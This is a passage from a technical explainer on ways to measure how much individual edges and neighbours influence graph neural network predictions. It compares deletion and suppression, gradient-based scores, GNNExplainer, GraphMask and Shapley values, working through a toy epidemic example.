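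If j sends 0 instead, the aggregate is 1. Suppressing j then has no effect, while deleting j doubles the aggregate to 2. The two can also change the aggregate in opposite directions. When all messages are positive, suppressing a neighbour always lowers the aggregate, but deleting one with a below-average message raises it.

Di Mauro and colleagues proved that deletion and suppression agree in a network of any depth that meets two conditions. First, adding a message of zero must not change the aggregate, which is true of a sum but not of a mean. Second, the coefficient of one edge must not depend on which other edges exist when the node features are fixed. Softmax attention breaks the second condition. The logistic attention of Murphy and colleagues seems to meet both, so its users would not have to choose between deletion and suppression, although Di Mauro and colleagues did not test it.

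Di Mauro and colleagues tested untrained networks on a small irregular graph, removing every possible set of edges. The table gives the largest difference in the networks' raw output score between deletion and suppression.

| Design | How it combines messages | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | Plain sum | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum version | Plain sum | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, mean version | Plain average | 0.410 |
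| GCN | Fixed weights based on numbers of neighbours | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Softmax attention | 0.715 |

Random parameters show only that the difference can arise, so Di Mauro and colleagues also trained networks to classify whole graphs from nine collections. For each trained network, they ranked the edges by importance twice, once for deletion and once for suppression. They then followed each ranking to remove up to half of the edges, first by deletion and then separately by suppression, and measured how far the output fell.

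For GIN, the two kinds of removal gave the same results up to rounding error. GCN and GATv2 together provided 11 usable combinations of dataset and design. In nine of them, the deletion ranking did better when the test used deletion, and the suppression ranking did better when the test used suppression. One exception was an artificial task about the distance between two shapes, where the suppression ranking did better on both tests. In 10 of the 11 combinations, switching the test from suppression to deletion improved the deletion ranking's performance relative to the suppression ranking's.

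Only three of the 11 combinations used GATv2, and all three involved molecules, so there is little evidence about attention networks. The interaction between ranking and test was smaller for GATv2 than for GCN on the same molecules (0.30 against 0.74 on one dataset, for example), but the two networks' raw output scores may be on different scales. None of the tasks involved predictions for individual nodes.

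Even if deleting the edges with the largest attention coefficients barely changes a prediction, the coefficients may still rank the neighbours correctly by the effect of suppression. A study therefore needs to specify which kind of removal it used so that readers can interpret what its result implies about the coefficients.

### Measures that stop before the readout

Kobayashi and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the message. This takes almost no extra computation and corrects one fault of the coefficient, which is that it ignores message length. In BERT, the separator token receives large weights, but an earlier study found that changing those weights does not affect the model's predictions of hidden words. The product of weight and message length is small for that token, which fits the finding. Kobayashi and colleagues also used a translation model to match German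 words with their English translations, and the matches were more accurate when they took message length into account.

The measure covers what j adds to the aggregate but not what the readout does with it. In the earlier example of a healthy contact whose message the readout discards, the healthy and the infected contact both score 0.8 × √5 ≈ 1.79. Multiplying the messages by the readout's first matrix before measuring their lengths reveals the cancellation, giving 0 for the healthy contact and 3.2 for the infected one. This still misses anything that happens later in the readout. GAtt, the path method of Shin and colleagues, has the same limitation.

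The sensitivity score of Xu and colleagues sums the absolute values in the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of i's final features with respect to j's input features. It includes the effect of j's features on the coefficients, which the product of weight and length leaves out. When they plotted the scores for trained GCNs, the patterns closely resembled the random walks their theory predicts. In those networks, which have no learned attention, a node's influence seems to depend largely on its position in the graph.

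The Jacobian score also leaves out any readout that follows the last layer. If a change in j's features moves i's final features only in a direction that the readout discards, the score is above zero although the prediction doesn't change. Differentiating the predicted probability instead fixes this. It is also faster, because one backward pass (a calculation of derivatives that takes about as long as running the network) gives the derivatives of a single number with respect to all inputs. It still measures only the effect of small changes, so it would miss most of the effect in the earlier example of a gate that opens when a contact becomes infected.

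### Gradients with respect to edges

A derivative can also measure an edge's influence. Each edge gets a gate g, which multiplies whatever passes along it and normally equals 1, and the edge's gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to g. He, Rafiey and colleagues proved that in a network without nonlinear functions, where each node adds up its messages, this gradient equals the effect of removing the edge from one layer. In experiments with ordinary networks, including graph attention networks of up to five layers, the gradients for each layer were similar to the effects of removal.

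In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well edge gradients work for eight graph models. For each node, they masked the 10% of edges within two steps that had the largest gradients. The score was high if masking these edges lowered the model's confidence and masking all the others did not. They then subtracted the score for randomly chosen edges.

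On a 100-point scale, three models' gradients had average leads over random edges of 24 to 31 points, and the other five had leads of 14 or less. Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few models' gradients consistently beat random choice. That wording seems too harsh on the graph attention network, whose gradients beat random edges by 26 points on a network of Wikipedia articles, 11 on Cora and 3 on Citeseer.

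Saturation can weaken gradients. Suppose i has two infected contacts, either of whom is enough to raise i's predicted probability of infection to 1, and the prediction is the smaller of 1 and g_j + g_k. With both gates open, the sum is 2, so a small change in either gate has no effect and both edge gradients are zero. Removing either contact alone also changes nothing, but removing both lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.

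Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the general formula. For edges, all gates open together from 0 to 1, and the score of edge e is

IG_e = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂g_e at the point where all gates equal t) dt,

where f is the output. The scores of all edges add up to the difference between the output with all gates open and the output with all gates closed. In the example, each gradient is 1 while t is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each contact scores 0.5.

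The scores do not show how the contacts work together. If the prediction were g_j × g_k, i would become infected only when both contacts were present, but each would still score 0.5, just as when either contact is enough. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that its method does not address interactions between inputs.

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that integrated gradients can produce edge scores if the network accepts edge weights. In an attention layer, the weight can act as a gate inside the softmax or on the finished message. Closing the gate inside the softmax deletes the edge, because the other coefficients grow, while closing it on the finished message only suppresses that message. Di Mauro and colleagues used these two placements to make their two rankings.

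They also show that approximating the integral can take a lot of computation. For GATv2, they started with 400 steps and doubled the number until the scores added up to within 5% of the correct total. Across all the designs, networks needed between 100 and 6,400 steps. Individual scores may still be wrong when the total is accurate, because errors in different edges can offset each other.

### GNNExplainer's fitted mask

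GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, fits a mask value ω between 0 and 1 for every edge that could affect a prediction. The usual version minimises

−ln P(predicted class, given the masked graph) + α Σ ω + β H.

The first term keeps the prediction intact. The second penalises large masks, and the entropy H pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. Fitting starts from random values and must be repeated for every prediction. Because the mask is fitted to the network's output, it can exclude an edge whose message the readout cancels.

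He et al. found that GNNExplainer works much more simply than its formula suggests. The fitting pushes an edge's mask value to 1 if increasing it always makes the predicted class more likely, and to 0 if increasing it always makes the class less likely. The result then depends on the sign of the edge's gradient, not its size.

They demonstrated this with a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, where grey neighbours don't count. GNNExplainer's masks had an average similarity of 0.998 (where 1 means identical up to scale) to masks that marked every edge with a positive gradient. When the network predicted "red", GNNExplainer gave both blue and grey neighbours a value of zero.

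In an epidemic, the explanation mask for a prediction of infection could therefore mark a nurse who hands out face masks as irrelevant, even if removing her would greatly raise the predicted risk. He and colleagues suggest fitting a second explanation mask for the opposite prediction. In the red and blue task, subtracting one mask from the other recovered the original gradients almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.974.

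In their tests on real data, few edges had gradients that changed sign as the mask value moved from 1 to 0 in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. The simple account is therefore less reliable for graph classification, though GNNExplainer's masks often still resembled the signs of the gradients there.

The mask also depends on its random starting values. Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph, with 100 optimisation steps per run, and often obtained weakly correlated rankings. In a separate trial, they tried up to 1,600 steps and found no number at which the rankings settled. A single GNNExplainer mask is therefore weak evidence about which neighbours matter. Averaging several runs might help, but if two explanations are equally good, the average may resemble neither.

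### GraphMask's learned rule

Fitting a separate mask for each prediction also risks what Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov call hindsight bias in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020). Because the search is set up to preserve a known prediction, it may find a smaller set of edges that gives the same prediction for a different reason.

Their method, GraphMask, learns one rule for the whole dataset. A small network looks at the features of sender and receiver and at the message between them, and decides whether to keep the message. It can't see the prediction. If it drops a message, GraphMask puts a learned constant vector b in its place:

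new message = m if kept, b if dropped.

Training minimises the number of messages kept while holding the change in the output below a fixed tolerance. It leaves the original network unchanged. The method selects messages separately in each layer, so an edge can matter in one layer but not in another.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested this on a task with a known answer. A central node has 6 to 12 coloured edges, and the network predicts whether more of them are colour x than colour y. To count correctly, it has to use all the edges of both colours and no others. The table shows how well each method recovered the required edges when x was in the majority.

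| Method | Share of selected edges that were correct | Share of correct edges found |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient set | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, one rule for all examples | 98.8% | 100.0% |

GNNExplainer and the exhaustive search typically kept only one edge of colour x, because one edge against none is also a majority. Integrated gradients found most of the correct edges, but its scores varied so much with the number of edges that no single threshold worked for every graph.

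This task suits GraphMask because a simple rule about colours gives the right answer. A question-answering network provided a harder test, but nobody knows which of its edges should matter. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges and changed accuracy by 0.4%. Most of the kept edges were in the first of three layers. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed the whole first layer, accuracy fell by 26%, compared with 7% for the last. GNNExplainer assigned just 4.3% of its total score to the first layer and integrated gradients 11.3%, so both appear to have understated that layer's importance.

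Another of their experiments, which bears directly on attention coefficients, used a network that identifies who did what to whom in a sentence and multiplies every message by a logistic gate. The gates averaged 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Dropping every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below average removed 42% of the messages and lowered the F1 score by 16.1%. GraphMask dropped at least 84% of the messages in two versions of the network but lowered the score by less than 1%.

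The comparison is uneven because GraphMask was trained to preserve the output, learning both which messages to drop and what to replace them with. Even without the comparison, the fall of 16.1% shows that messages with low gates mattered a good deal, at least collectively, so treating a low gate as a sign of irrelevance would have been a mistake.

GraphMask can also miss influential neighbours. If a neighbour always sends the same message, the learned baseline b can reproduce it, and GraphMask will mark the message as superfluous even if the prediction would fail without it. The method therefore identifies neighbours whose particular message matters. It gives only a decision to keep or drop each message, not the size of its effect.

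### Neighbours that matter jointly

Ying and colleagues point out that an edge may matter only in combination with others, for instance when it completes a cycle. Shapley values, a concept from game theory, account for such combinations. The Shapley value of neighbour j is the average change in the output when j is added, taken over every order in which the neighbours could be added.

The three infected contacts, who each have a 20% chance of infecting i, together give i a risk of 48.8%. Removing any one of them lowers the risk by 12.8 percentage points, so the three removals account for only 38.4 points. If the contacts are added one at a time, the first adds 20 points, the second 16 and the third 12.8. Each contact is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each has a Shapley value equal to the average of these, about 16.3 points, and the three values add up to the full 48.8.

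Shapley values depend on how the network treats absent neighbours, so they also require a choice between suppression and deletion. They combine each neighbour's separate effect and its interactions with other neighbours into one number. In both the example where either contact is enough and the example where both are necessary, each contact has a Shapley value of 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients. Distinguishing the two examples requires removing the contacts both separately and together.

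Exact calculation needs one run for every possible subset of neighbours, which means 16 runs for four neighbours and over a million for twenty. Schlichtkrull and colleagues consider such methods to require too much computation for graphs with thousands of edges. One can instead average over a random sample of orders or restrict the search. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes SubgraphX, which searches for connected parts of the graph, guided by a game-theoretic measure of each part's contribution.

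The table compares the cost of explaining one prediction, and whether each method takes account of a message that the readout discards.

| Method | Approximate cost | Accounts for the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each neighbour separately | One run per neighbour | Yes |
| Weight times message length | One run | No |
| Jacobian of the final features | One backward pass per feature | No |
| Gradient of the output | One backward pass | Yes |
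| Integrated gradients | Hundreds or thousands of backward passes | Yes |
| GNNExplainer | About 100 optimisation steps, several times over | Yes |
| GraphMask | Training once per network, then about two runs | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | One run per subset of neighbours | Yes |

For a node with a few dozen neighbours, removing each one separately takes little compute, is easy to understand, and gives the exact effect of each removal. The more elaborate methods are worth using mainly when neighbours can substitute for one another or when there are too many edges to test individually.

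### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods except weight times message length and the plain gradients run the network on something other than the original graph, so inputs unlike the training data can distort their results.

Deleting a bond can produce a chemically impossible molecule, while suppressing a message keeps the graph intact but can create an aggregate that never occurs in training. For example, if every message lies between 1 and 5, so does every softmax average. Suppose j sends 1 with a coefficient of 0.9 and k sends 5 with a coefficient of 0.1. The aggregate is 1.4, and suppressing j's message lowers it to 0.5, which is below any value the readout received in training.

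With logistic attention, removing a contact gives the same sum as for an otherwise identical person who never had that contact. This is usually a realistic input, but not always. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that a network trained only on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have few. In their method, a dropped neighbour still sends a constant vector b, which is meant to prevent this. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are more prone to this problem because they also use graphs in which nearly all neighbours are missing or greatly weakened.

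Di Mauro and colleagues mention that some researchers retrain the network on altered graphs before testing it. The test graphs then resemble the training graphs, but the retrained network may have learned to rely on other neighbours, so its predictions are not good evidence about the original network.

The safest test is often to change a neighbour's state to another that occurs in the data. Setting a contact to healthy gives the model a normal input, unlike setting the contact's message to zero. Even then, the resulting combination may be rare, such as one healthy person in a household where everyone else is ill.

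### Matching the measurement to the question

Each of the five meanings of influence needs a different measurement, and one small layer shows how far the results can diverge. Person i has two infected contacts, j and k (state 1), and one healthy contact, l (state 0). The attention score is 0.693 times the contact's state, so the exponentials in the softmax are 2, 2 and 1, and the coefficients are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Each contact's message is 1 plus four times its state, which gives 5, 5 and 1. The aggregate is 4.2, and the readout divides it by 10 to get a predicted risk of 0.42.

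| Question | Measurement | Result for j (infected) | Result for l (healthy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the risk respond to a slight change in the contact's state? | Differentiate the risk, including the coefficients | +0.18 per unit | +0.04 per unit |
| What if the contact were in the other state? | Switch the state and rerun everything | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| What does the contact's message add, given the current coefficients? | Set the message to zero and keep the coefficients | −0.20 | −0.02 |
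| What would the model predict without this edge? | Delete the edge and rerun everything | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| What would happen to i if someone intervened on the contact? | An experiment, or a causal argument from outside the model | Unknown | Unknown |

The coefficient of j, the infected contact, is twice that of l, the healthy one, but none of the measurements gives this ratio. The infected contact matters ten times as much under suppression, five times as much by sensitivity and 1.5 times as much when the contacts' states switch. Under deletion, the healthy contact matters more. Deleting l raises the predicted risk as much as infecting l would, because in both cases the network averages only infected contacts. A real epidemic would not behave like this, so the result reflects a fault in the model as well as a property of the measurement.

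Deleting neighbours in groups can give different results from deleting them one at a time. Deleting j or k alone lowers the risk by about 0.05, because most of the weight shifts to the other infected contact. Deleting both leaves only l and lowers the risk by 0.32, three times the sum of the separate effects. If we treat a person without contacts as having zero risk, the Shapley values under deletion are 0.23 for j, 0.23 for k and −0.04 for l.

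In a network with several layers or heads, measuring an edge's influence on the final prediction requires suppressing its message in every layer and head, since blocking it in one place may leave other routes open. An undirected connection consists of two edges. If only the edge from j to i is removed, i can still influence j, and that influence can return to i by another path in a later layer. Di Mauro and colleagues found that some of their results changed when they measured the predicted probability instead of the raw score. They recommend reporting the kind of removal, the unit of removal and the output measured, and trying both kinds of removal when the research question doesn't determine which to use.
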